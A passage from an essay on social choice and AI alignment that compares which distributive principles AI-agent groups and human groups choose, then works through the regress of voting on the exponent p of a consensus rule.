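| 33 AI groups, US models | 4 | 2 | 21 | 0 | 6 |
| 33 AI groups, Chinese models | 14 | 0 | 15 | 0 | 4 |
| 34 AI groups, English personas | 0 | 0 | 30 | 0 | 4 |
| 34 AI groups, Mandarin personas | 1 | 0 | 27 | 0 | 6 |
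| 34 AI groups, Spanish personas | 0 | 0 | 17 | 2 | 15 |

Deck and colleagues conclude that AI groups agree more readily than people. But according to Frohlich and Oppenheimer, the only human groups that failed to agree were seven in Warsaw, where the experimenters asked for a vote after five minutes and stopped at the first impasse. Every group that needed unanimity and didn't have these limits reached agreement.

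Chinese AI models chose the highest floor in 42 per cent of groups, US models in 12 per cent, and people in 3 per cent. A government that used AI agents to predict which principle its citizens would choose could get a different answer if it changed supplier.

### What people's choices can establish

A popular principle may still be wrong. Neuman (2026) points out in *Justice After Identity* that strong public support would not make a discriminatory policy just. He treats people's preferences as evidence about how a machine should behave, but not as the final standard.

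Frohlich and Oppenheimer think a principle gains some ethical standing when people agree on it under impartial conditions, provided that the choice does not simply reflect their backgrounds. Polish and North American students differed in their attitudes to risk and individual effort, yet they chose similar principles. Their agreement is better evidence than an opinion poll, because assigning incomes at random removes one common source of bias. But it does not remove prejudice or bad reasoning, and a sample of students leaves out most of the people whom a principle of distribution would affect.

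Evidence about which principle people choose matters more for representing a society than for finding the correct principle. Citizens can reasonably object when a public machine distributes benefits by a principle that nearly all of them would reject. On present evidence, this is a reason not to use pure maximin for incomes when a guaranteed floor is available.

The participants' preference is not a reason to choose any particular p for the consensus rule. They were deciding how to share out benefits, not how to combine conflicting moral judgements, and someone might want a minimum income but a simple majority on matters of opinion. Their favourite principle, maximising the average subject to a fixed minimum, also doesn't correspond to any value of p.

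### Voting on p

A society could instead vote directly on p, but it would need a rule for combining the votes. Suppose 60 citizens rank p = 1 first, then 2, then ∞, and 40 rank them in reverse. If a first place earns 1 point and a second place half a point, p = 1 wins with 60 points, against 50 for p = 2 and 40 for p = ∞. If the winner is the option that the fewest people rank last, p = 2 wins, because nobody ranks it last.

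Under Armstrong and Mattei's assumptions, the first method is best for average welfare and the second is best for the welfare of the worst-off, so choosing a method already favours one principle. A second vote to choose the method would also need a counting rule, which would itself have to be chosen, and so on indefinitely.

The form of the ballot can also settle the choice of principle in advance. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) explains that one comparison from each person cannot distinguish a population that is indifferent between two options from one that is split between strong opposing preferences, because each option gets half the votes in both cases. A society that collects only such votes cannot count them in a way that protects whoever has most at stake.

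One way to stop the regress is to look for a p that would choose itself. Since nobody can average infinity with other numbers, suppose people's votes are recorded as 1/p, which is 1 for p = 1 and 0 for p = ∞. If 20 people want p = 1 and 80 want p = ∞, combining their votes at p = ∞ gives the midpoint, ½, which means p = 2. Combining them at p = 2 gives the mean, 0.2, which means p = 5. Repeating the process gives about 2.4, then 3.7, and eventually settles at 3. At p = 3, the earlier formula for two groups gives

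x / (1 − x) = (20 / 80)^(1/2) = 1/2

so x is ⅓, and p is 3 again.

Nobody voted for 3, and the answer depends on how the votes are recorded. Recording them as 1/p² instead would give about 2.1. The median vote avoids this problem, but taking it means using the consensus rule at p = 1, so the larger camp would get everything it wants.

Unanimity is a better stopping point where people can reach it. If everybody proposes the same p, the consensus rule returns that p whatever exponent it uses to combine the proposals. Frohlich and Oppenheimer's groups show that five people can agree when they have time to talk and a reason to settle. A country of millions is unlikely to agree, and somebody would have to decide what happens until it did.

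People can sometimes agree on a verdict without agreeing on an exact value of p. For the five ratings in the running example, the action is approved if p is below about 2.76 and rejected if p is higher, so people who want p = 1 and people who want p = 2 reach the same verdict. If the proposed values fall on both sides of 2.76, someone still has to decide between them.

In practice, a legislature or a court would probably make that decision, within constitutional rights that no value of p could override. This ends the regress if citizens accept the institution's authority for other reasons, such as having an equal vote in choosing its members. They don't need to have voted for majority rule first, just as they don't for decisions about taxes or roads.
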